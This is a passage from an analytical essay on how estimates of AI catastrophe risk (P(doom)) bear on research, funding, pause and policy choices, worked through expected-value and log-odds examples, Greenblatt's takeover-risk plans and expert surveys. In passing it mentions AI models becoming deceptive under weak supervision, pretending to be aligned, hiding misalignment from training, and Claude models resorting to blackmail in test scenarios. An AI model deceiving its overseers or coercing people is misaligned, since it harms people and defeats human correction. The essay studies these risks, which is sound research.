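The example assumes a large effect, though. If 20% and 30% are humanity's overall chances of success, and the work helps only in the optimistic and intermediate scenarios, it has to raise the chance of success in those scenarios by an average of 15 percentage points. Few research programmes could be expected to do that. Another reader pointed out that the comparison also depends on how many other people are already doing the work.

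The employee had other reasons for starting with easy methods. Anthropic had begun with the simplest approach to alignment it could think of, writing better instructions for the model, and then moved on to the next simplest. Researchers could build on each method and compare later ones with it. In many pessimistic scenarios, easy methods appear to work and then fail, so researchers need models trained with those methods to study how the failure happens. For instance, they might deliberately supervise a weak model badly to see whether it becomes deceptive, before a stronger model does so under ordinary supervision.

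A critic replied that the best actions in an optimistic scenario may be harmful in a pessimistic one. Anthropic builds increasingly powerful models partly because it wants to study them. That is fairly safe if alignment is easy and problems appear gradually. But abilities can appear suddenly. The critic cited Anthropic's own finding that models could hardly add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy to about 80%. If dangerous abilities appear as suddenly, building a larger model to learn about them could be disastrous.

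This is a good objection to a careless version of the rule. W includes every scenario in which the project changes the outcome, including those in which it makes things worse. Someone who says "we can't do much if alignment is that hard" may be right about how little good they could do in that scenario and still underestimate the harm they could do.

### How convenient assumptions multiply

In 2022, Yudkowsky had already criticized a more extreme form of this reasoning in a post that urged readers to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity", because he no longer thought survival was a realistic goal. An imaginary questioner in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone will die if it can't. Yudkowsky answers that this person has stopped living in the real world.

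His main practical objection is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they would be doomed if it were true, so they may as well assume it isn't. If there were ever a good argument for betting everything on something improbable, he writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever."

Suppose a researcher's plan will work only if powerful AI is at least ten years away, governments agree to regulate it, and today's alignment methods also work on superintelligence. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 30% chance of being true, the plan has a 2.7% chance of applying (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

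Suppose such a plan would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if all three assumptions are true, while a modest project would raise it by 2 points and needs only one of them. The plan's expected gain is 0.027 × 20 = 0.54 points, slightly less than the modest project's 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. But to somebody who has already accepted the assumptions, the plan seems ten times better. Adding a fourth assumption at 30% would reduce the plan's expected gain to 0.16 points.

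Assumptions that support one another are more likely to all be true than if they were independent. If regulation would slow AI down, the chance that powerful AI is ten years away might be 60% once governments have agreed to regulate it. The plan would then have a 5.4% chance of applying and be worth about 1.1 points, making it the better choice again. A researcher therefore needs to estimate the probability of each assumption given the ones already made, as Carlsmith did with the steps to an AI takeover.

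The expected-value formula already includes the probability of W, so the multiplication doesn't refute the rule. It does count against using the rule to choose a scenario and then forgetting how unlikely that scenario was.

Yudkowsky also thinks they picture success wrongly. If humanity survives, he expects the reason to be that something nobody predicted went well and people were ready to take advantage of it. The specific lucky break that a plan depends on is much less likely than some lucky break occurring. Suppose there are ten possible breaks, each with a 1% chance, and at most one will happen. A plan that raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points after one particular break adds 0.2 points overall. General preparation that raises it by only 5 points, but after any of the breaks, adds 0.5.

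Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic about how often plans work. He thinks that in a field as hard as alignment, a plan that seems certain to succeed might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He bases this on comparisons with rocketry and computer security, where mistakes usually make things worse. Some simple ideas have since done better than that, including the practice scenarios that stopped Claude models from resorting to blackmail, but he was writing about far more powerful systems.

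### Counting progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky defines dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. He wanted a unit that would still show progress when the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would look like going "from 0% to 0%". He chose it partly to keep people motivated, but it also helps people with very different estimates compare projects.

Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims in the post but liked the unit for this reason. He imagined that researchers had solved an important theoretical problem in alignment, which might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's odds of survival would then rise by a factor of 2.25 and Yudkowsky's by a factor of 2.02, so they would almost agree about how much the result helped, even though the percentages make it sound far more important to Christiano.

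When survival has a single overall probability, the project that raises the log-odds of survival most also raises the probability most. The two measures can favor different projects when researchers score each project separately in each scenario and then average the scores. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and the chance of survival is 1% in the first and 50% in the second. A theory project would double the odds of survival in the first scenario, and an engineering project would raise the odds by a fifth in the second.

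| | Theory project | Engineering project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival in the scenario it helps | 1% → 2% | 50% → 54.5% |
| Average gain in log-odds | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Gain in the overall chance of survival | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |

Anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the engineering project, because it is more than four times as good as the theory project when measured by the chance of survival, even though the theory project is nearly four times as good when measured by average log-odds.

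Gambles cause a similar problem. The sweeping law considered earlier, which is equally likely to double or halve the odds of survival, has on average no effect on the log-odds. But it would raise a 10% chance of survival to an average of 11.7%, so a pessimist who counted only log-odds would miss a reason to support it.

Yudkowsky seems to have used both measures, log-odds to judge which actions help and the probability curve to decide how hard to work. He writes that he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort changes the probability most there, and that he later eased off.

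### Success with modest effort and some luck

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and had no surprising insights. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but he didn't want people to relax, because he thought humanity was in the range where extra effort is most valuable.

In his account, the first AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Companies could improve the odds with fairly ordinary measures, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous and rewarding them when people find the argument sound. If most of the human-level systems were safe, people could use them to study alignment, find security holes or gather evidence that convinces governments to act. Even then, somebody would have to prevent the development of more dangerous systems.

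Karnofsky discussed three objections: AI might go from human-level to far beyond it too quickly, human-level AI might already have ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. Yudkowsky's multiplication applies here too. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance that all three are wrong would be about 22%, which is low but enough for Karnofsky's claim.

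When he wrote, he was encouraged that the best models had received very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed that the situation would get worse. Companies did greatly expand reinforcement learning in 2025, but models now also audit other models, much as he had hoped.

Karnofsky describes a common view that only a miracle can save humanity, so the only useful work is to buy time for one and support brilliant people who might produce it. But if ordinary improvements can add to good luck, many less glamorous jobs also matter, such as writing safety standards, improving security and earning regulators' trust. He compares weak safety measures to a mosquito net with holes, which may still prevent malaria. He also suspects some people prefer the miracle view because they would rather do theory than public relations.

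### Planning for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt's five plans, from October 2025, replace a vague hope of success with particular political conditions. They differ mainly in how much time safety researchers get:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and slow, controlled AI development.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years over its rivals and spends it on safety.
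- **Plan C:** the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months.
- **Plan D:** the company won't slow down much, and perhaps ten people inside it try to reduce the risk.
- **Plan E:** hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A, about 45% in Plan D and 75% in Plan E. He has since lowered his estimate of how much political will would help. Under Plans C and D, researchers would have to hand much of the safety work over to AI systems quickly, before anyone could be sure that doing so was safe. He still thinks most effort should go to these two plans, given how likely and how dangerous each plan is. That gives staff and leaders at AI companies an especially important role.

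Greenblatt later became one of six authors of *AI 2040*, a much more detailed version of Plan A that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend this plan but don't predict it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives their estimates for the plan and its alternatives. The plans differ a little from Greenblatt's original five. Plan B now involves sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and Plan C has versions with and without US regulation.

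We calculated the last column below ourselves, using the midpoint of each probability range. It shows how many percentage points a project would add to the overall chance of avoiding takeover if it raised the log-odds by 0.1 under that plan alone.

| Plan | Probability that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover under it | Points gained overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 0.2 |
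| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% | 0.3 |
| C with regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 0.4 |
| C without regulation | 10–20% | 40% | 0.4 |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 0.7 |

Plan D ranks first because it is the most likely to happen, even though it has the lowest chance of success in the table. Together, Plan D and the two versions of Plan C account for about three-quarters of the total, which supports Greenblatt's advice. Someone who worked only on the plan with the highest chance of success would choose Plan A, which ranks last.

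Plan D also has the fewest people working on safety. The scenario's estimate is about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D, compared with a million under Plan A. If every doubling of the work removes the same share of the risk, one more researcher-year removes about 5,000 times as large a share under Plan D as under Plan A. Much of the alignment research for Plan A can therefore wait until there is a slowdown, but ways to check that countries are keeping to a deal are needed before then, because there may be no deal without them.

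In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, the AI Futures Project asks for several such tools, including equipment to show that a data centre is only running existing models and not training new ones. The list also covers secret AI projects and the design of a regulator. The AI Futures Project says that many of these proposals are useful only if something like Plan A happens, but it also asks for detailed scenarios of plans that are worse than Plan A and easier to carry out.

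Greenblatt and the scenario's lead author, Thomas Larsen, have also drafted a roadmap for a responsible company under Plan C. The company would use AI systems for safety research while limiting the damage they could do. Before handing them control of further AI development, it would pause while its researchers tested whether the systems were competent and trustworthy enough. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover may still be the most likely outcome. The roadmap also includes work on verifying international agreements, which could give the company more time or make Plan A possible. A researcher who builds verification tools is therefore useful under both plans.

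The head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI criticises Greenblatt's framework for covering only the choice of which plan to prepare for, and not the possibility of changing which plan happens. He acknowledges that his own organisation would benefit if more money went to changing which plan happens. On the estimates in the table, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 percentage points. A campaign that moved one and a half percentage points would do as much good as the project for Plan D.

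The authors should disagree about this trade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 10%, while Greenblatt puts it at 55%. The authors' estimates for Plan A are much closer together, at 70–81%. To match a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of avoiding takeover under Plan D, a campaign would have to shift less than half a percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A by Kokotajlo's figures, and about three to five points by Greenblatt's.

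According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so US regulation could slow both countries down, and campaigners may not need to start with an international deal.

### When a whole field follows the rule

If every researcher picks the scenario where one person's work seems most valuable, they may all pick the same one. Suppose the field has 300 researchers and two scenarios to prepare for, one of medium difficulty with a 50% chance of happening and a hard one with a 20% chance. In either scenario, the first 100 researchers preparing for it raise the chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points, the next 100 by 5, and the last 100 by 2.5.

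If all 300 prepare for the middle scenario, they raise the overall chance of survival by 0.5 × 17.5 = 8.75 points. If 100 of them prepare for the hard scenario instead, the gain is 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.5 points. The hard scenario is less likely and no easier to improve, but it deserves a third of the field because the obvious work in the middle scenario is already under way. A newcomer can use the rule safely only after finding out what everyone else is doing. A funder that supports many teams can divide them between the scenarios directly.

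The Anthropic employee likewise said that not everyone should work on scenarios of medium difficulty. Disagreement about P(doom) can help the field cover more scenarios, because optimists may improve current methods while pessimists look for alternatives or campaign for a halt.

Duplication is less wasteful in some kinds of work. The think tank head argues that a minister who hears a warning from one group may ignore it, but may act after hearing it from several independent ones. If so, the second hundred people working in governance might achieve more than the first hundred. He wants funders to stop rejecting governance projects for being similar to existing ones.

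Spreading researchers across scenarios doesn't help if work for one scenario does damage in another. Suppose a new training method stops models from visibly misbehaving. If alignment is easy, the method also fixes the underlying problem and raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. If alignment is hard, the method only hides the problem, and without visible misbehaviour as a warning, the chance that the company stops in time falls from 30% to 10%.

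The method then gains 10 points in the easy scenario and loses 20 in the hard one, so it does more good than harm only if the easy scenario is more than twice as likely. But if another team develops a test that detects hidden misalignment often enough to bring the chance of stopping back up to 25%, the loss in the hard scenario shrinks to 5 points, and the method would be worth using even if the hard scenario were somewhat more likely than the easy one.

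## Decisions that do turn on the size of the risk

Harsimony argued that a more precise P(doom) would hardly change anyone's priorities. Carl Shulman replied that his own experience of setting priorities was the opposite, though he was discussing larger decisions than which alignment project to pick. He wrote that credible estimates are critical for dividing money between causes, and even more so for working out whether some actions help or harm.

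### Budgets and races

In Jones's model, halving the assumed risk over the next decade from 1% to 0.5% roughly halves the best level of spending. At 0.2%, with his other central assumptions unchanged, the best level is zero, because people would gain more from spending even the first dollar on themselves. These results are consistent with Harsimony's claim, which was only about risks above 1%.

Shulman's point about help and harm is harder to answer. His example is a race to build AGI, where a government or company has to weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of what a rival would do with AGI. Suppose a government thinks that extra care would remove a fifth of the accident risk, r. The delay would also create a 10% chance that a rival builds AGI first, and the government thinks this would destroy 30% of the value of the future. The expected value of the future, as a fraction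 of its value if all goes well, is then

racing: 1 − r

taking care: (1 − 0.8r) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3)

Racing and taking care are equally good when r is about 13%. When r is 5%, racing is slightly better (0.95 against 0.93). When r is 90%, taking care is far better (0.27 against 0.10).

Harsimony replied that a risk above 1% should be enough to make governments and companies very cautious. In this example, the threshold is as low as 1% only if the government thinks a rival's victory would destroy about 2% of the future's value. If it thinks the loss would be 60%, the threshold is 24%. Racing will therefore attract governments that fear their rivals, even at risks harsimony considers obviously too high, and raising the risk estimate from 10% to 30% could change their minds.

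Shulman quotes Karnofsky on a similar choice for funders. If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard and needs "heroic coordination", Karnofsky thought funders could spend a huge amount on spreading those arguments and pushing for cooperation. If there were good arguments that it isn't so hard, they could spend that money instead on speeding up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely. The two programmes work against each other, so a funder who misjudged the difficulty could make things worse.

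### A funder that named its thresholds

One funder did publish which changes in its estimates would matter to it. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Nick Beckstead and four colleagues set out the beliefs behind their AI grants and offered to pay anyone who could change them. They suspected that AI risk might be "a misguided sideshow", that it might deserve even more of their attention, or that they might be working on the wrong parts of it. The answer would affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

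| Question | The fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2100? | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund also offered smaller prizes for useful essays that didn't change an estimate as much. Entrants might doubt that a funder would admit to having wasted millions, so a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) could also award prizes to essays the fund had passed over.

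The fund paid only for large changes because these would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. Nobody would have won $500,000 for moving the estimate from 15% to 12%, so harsimony was right that a funder can manage without much precision. But 7% and 35% are both well inside the range that harsimony thought made little difference.

On the log-odds curve, a small project worth 100 units when the risk is 15% is worth about 51 at 7% and about 178 at 35%, which suggests why a funder with several causes would care about the size of the risk. The probability of AGI matters too. With a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, and if the 15% applies to AGI that arrives by then, the chance of a catastrophe from it is 20% × 15% = 3%. That chance would be 0.7% at both lower thresholds and about 16% at both upper ones, a range wide enough to change how AI compares with pandemics. The announcement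 gave no budget for any of these positions, so the amount of money that would have moved is unknown. The estimates were Beckstead's own betting odds, which his colleagues didn't necessarily share.

The fund never had to act on its thresholds. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, a month before the contest was due to close. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

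Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety, soon promised its own contest, partly so that work people had already begun wouldn't be wasted. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on two of the same questions, the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. They offered a total of $225,000 to six winners, who didn't have to move an estimate past any threshold.

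The contest drew 135 entries. The winners, as Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, were:

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
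| $37,500 | David Wheaton | The chance that AI will by default only pretend to be aligned is below 1% |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | What comparable cases suggest about AGI catastrophe and takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation is probably no existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Most of the probability belongs to low-risk cases |

At least five of the six gave reasons to expect AGI later or to fear it less. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

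There is no clear public evidence that any of this changed Open Philanthropy's grants. Schukraft reported no such change, and warned that the judges did not endorse every argument they had rewarded. Open Philanthropy did recommend $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute's future work, but it did so in December 2022, before the contest opened. The essays may still have influenced grant-makers in ways nobody recorded.

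### How much risk would justify a pause

Pausing AI development would delay whatever good AI can do, so a pause makes sense only if the risk is high enough. The thresholds people have calculated run from about 2% to 97%.

The highest comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive is going to die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everybody, it raises average life expectancy when

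(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold falls to 33%.

Jones reached much lower thresholds by considering income. In his earlier calculations, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how much people value becoming richer. If they value each doubling of income equally, they should accept a 33% risk. If extra income soon stops mattering much to them, which Jones thinks is more realistic, they should accept at most 2%. But if AI also halves death rates, people in this second case should accept about 25%.

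| What AI would bring if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, for people who soon tire of extra income | 2% or less |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, for the same people | About 25% |
| 10% growth, for people who value each doubling of income equally | 33% |
| 20 more years of life each | 33% |
| 1,360 more years of life each | 97% |

Two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% could therefore disagree about pausing AI development because one expects AI to cure ageing and the other expects it only to improve consumer goods such as televisions.

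All these thresholds compare AI now with no AI at all. Most proposals for a pause would let development resume once it is safer, so the more useful question is whether to wait another year. On Bostrom's figures, about one person in 40 dies each year. Someone who wants to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive should therefore wait only if a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by at least a fortieth of its current value. If the risk is 5%, the year's work has to remove nearly half of it, whereas if the risk is 90%, lowering it by about 0.2 percentage points is enough.

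The best length of delay also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If each year of work removes half of the remaining risk, the best delay is about four years. If it removes a tenth, the best delay is about nine years, because progress is slower but still worth waiting for. If it removes only a hundredth, launching immediately is better, because too many people would die during the wait for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the best delay usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

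His paper deliberately counts only people who already exist. If future generations count as well, the deaths during a delay are a tiny part of what is at stake, and the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, someone who puts the AI risk at 5% should wait if a year's work would remove about 2% of that risk. When only existing people count, the work would have to remove nearly half. Even so, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He adds that selfish developers should accept a higher risk than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques may only encourage them to launch sooner.

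In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, is one of the existing people Bostrom's calculation is meant to benefit. Another critic points out that Bostrom uses P(doom) to mean the expected share of people who die. Under his simplest model, it would therefore be better to kill 97% of humanity if the other 3% each gained another 1,400 years, because average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

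A safety researcher doesn't get to decide whether the world pauses, but may have to choose between doing research and campaigning for a pause. Suppose a small team could spend a year on research that removes 0.2% of the risk, or on a campaign that makes a pause one percentage point more likely. A pause would halve the risk, but its costs, from delayed medicines to badly enforced rules, would be as bad as ten extra percentage points of risk. The team's best choice then depends on the risk without a pause:

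- **Below 20%:** a pause would do more harm than good, so the campaign would too.
- **From 20% to 33%:** a pause would be worth having, but the team would achieve more through research.
- **Above 33%:** the team should campaign.

If the downsides of a pause were half as large, both thresholds would halve. If a pause would remove only a quarter of the risk, it would be worth having if P(doom) were above 40%, but the team should do research however high P(doom) was. The conclusion therefore depends on how well a pause would work, as well as on P(doom).

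These thresholds should be compared with the risk without a pause, which can be much higher than someone's overall estimate. In a 2025 written debate hosted by Toby Tremlett, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction this century at about 90% without a global moratorium on superintelligence, which he advocates. Someone might agree with him but think that a moratorium has a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall P(doom) would be 50%, which understates their reason to campaign because it already includes a 50% chance that the campaign succeeds.

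### A safer future or a better one

P(doom) also affects the choice between preventing a catastrophe and improving the future if we survive. The philosopher William MacAskill argued for the second in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). Forethought treats the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of survival and F is how good the future would be if we survive. Making survival certain multiplies that value by 1/S. The future becomes only 1.25 times as valuable if S is 80%, but five times as valuable if S is 20%.

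MacAskill thinks the chance of survival this century is above 80%, but that a surviving humanity would achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future perfect for those who survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising what a surviving humanity achieves from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

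With F still at 10%, the comparison looks very different to a pessimist:

| P(doom) | Perfect safety multiplies value by | Points gained from perfect safety | Points gained from a perfect future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.5 | 85.5 | 171 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The ratio is the odds of survival divided by the odds corresponding to F, so the two problems are equally large when S equals F. The researcher who puts P(doom) at 5% should consider the shortfall in quality 171 times as big a problem as the risk, while the researcher who puts it at 90% should consider them the same size.

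Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the size of each is only part of the comparison. Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, and that these two factors roughly cancel. If these guesses are right, work on quality would be far more important for anyone with a low P(doom). MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important, because he regards tractability as the weakest part of his argument. Safety teams can do useful alignment research on their own, but rights for AI systems or rules for using space would probably need laws and treaties. Work on these questions might also take years to show results, and superintelligence may already exist by then.

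In Tremlett's debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the related worry that extinction is permanent, while a change in society's values could easily fade over the centuries. He asked whether MacAskill's case therefore depended on some event soon that would fix humanity's values or institutions in place. MacAskill answered that he thinks such a lock-in is quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, perhaps because AGI enforces a set of institutions, or because whoever settles a star system can defend it indefinitely. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. If he is right about that, and if values would otherwise fade, F may be a large problem but hard for anyone to affect.

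F also depends on moral views. MacAskill describes a future in which a large, happy population lives peacefully on a restored Earth for five billion years but never leaves the Solar System. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of happy people would consider this almost worthless compared with settling 10²² stars. Most people would call it close to ideal, and MacAskill admits he shares that intuition. If F were 90% instead of 10%, perfect safety would be worth more than twice as much as a perfect future, even at a P(doom) of 20%.

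Even S depends on what counts as survival. The debate was about the extinction of all intelligent life on Earth, including AI. Fin Moorhouse, who works with MacAskill, put the chance of that well below 1% this century, because he could hardly imagine a catastrophe that left no AI behind. Colbourn put the same chance at 90%, but he doubted that the AI systems left behind would count as life or matter morally. Someone who expects an AI takeover therefore has to decide whether its aftermath counts as survival. If it does, making that future less bad is work on F, and if it doesn't, the only way to help is to prevent the takeover.

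### When a high risk makes safety work more valuable

Forethought's model treats survival beyond this century as a constant, but people who think humanity is in great danger now may expect it to remain so. Thorstad examines what follows in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

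v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving the present century secures its own value, v, and the chance of all the later ones, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. Now suppose some project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the project is worth

fr × v/r = fv

In this model, a high risk doesn't make safety work more valuable, because the size of the risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk prevents ten percentage points of risk, and survival is worth five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk prevents only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the reduction is also worth half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

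The result is worse for pessimists if a project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, because each point is then worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. It doesn't help them either if the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. Cutting the risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r, which is also higher when the risk is low.

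The main reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies that can destroy them, and that those that survive become much safer. In Thorstad's analogy, if you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could then expect a long life, you would do a great deal to survive the weekend. If you faced the same daily risk for a year, you would almost certainly die anyway, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

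The table applies Thorstad's formula to a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming that the risk falls to 0.1% a century once the dangerous period ends.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value if the risk is 5% a century | Value if it is 20% | Value if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 5v | 20v | 90v |
| Two centuries | 4.8v | 16v | 9.1v |
| Ten centuries | 3.2v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
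| For ever | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts only one century, the project is worth eighteen times as much at 90% as at 5%, because it removes eighteen times as much risk. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the project is worth over thirty times as much at 5% as at 90%. Whether a high P(doom) is a reason to work on safety therefore depends on how long a researcher expects the danger to last.

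Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short. Pessimists argue that new technology has made humanity more dangerous to itself, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single group instead of as rival nations. But Thorstad calculates that even for a country with only 5% of the world's people, uniting the world would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to whoever is in charge, and India and China each already have more than 15%. Bringing a 20% risk down to 0.01% would mean reducing it 2,000-fold, far more than that twentyfold increase in importance.

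Thorstad made the same argument in a forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and one reader thought he was too pessimistic about later centuries. Even a risk of 0.01% a century would make it practically impossible for humanity to last ten billion years, which the reader found absurd. The reader argued that engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by factors larger than 2,000, and that a civilisation trying to survive ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane.

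Thorstad also leaves out the argument that matters most for P(doom). AI might end the dangerous period itself, for instance if one well-aligned system could manage all the other threats to humanity. For someone who expects this, most of the AI risk comes during a single transition, so the first row of the table applies. Even if they give it only a 10% chance and otherwise expect the danger to last forever, the project is worth about 9.1v if this century's risk is 90% and 0.6v if it is 5%. The pessimist therefore still has much more reason to work on safety. Thorstad would object to the 10%, because he thinks a claim this strong needs a detailed argument before anyone assigns it a substantial probability.

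People who care mainly about those now alive can ignore this dispute. Cutting the risk of imminent extinction by a tenth saves 40 million of today's eight billion people in expectation if the risk is 5%, and 720 million if it is 90%, regardless of what happens in later centuries. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

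## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to act on

A government deciding whether to race for AGI, or a campaigner deciding whether to push for a pause, may need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 30%. Individual estimates vary too widely to help much. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts P(doom) below 0.01%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), while *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Surveys of larger groups give less extreme estimates, but their results also differ.

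### What the surveys found

The best-known survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without giving a deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. An audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before a public event, and its median was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people.

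In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question about the probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Their median estimate was 25%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026, in which the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave one estimate assuming slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

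| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean of 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | 40–60% | Mean of 50.5% |
| 59 existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14–50%, full range 5–95% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | – |
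| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% | – |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The models' estimates are far closer together than those of human experts, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

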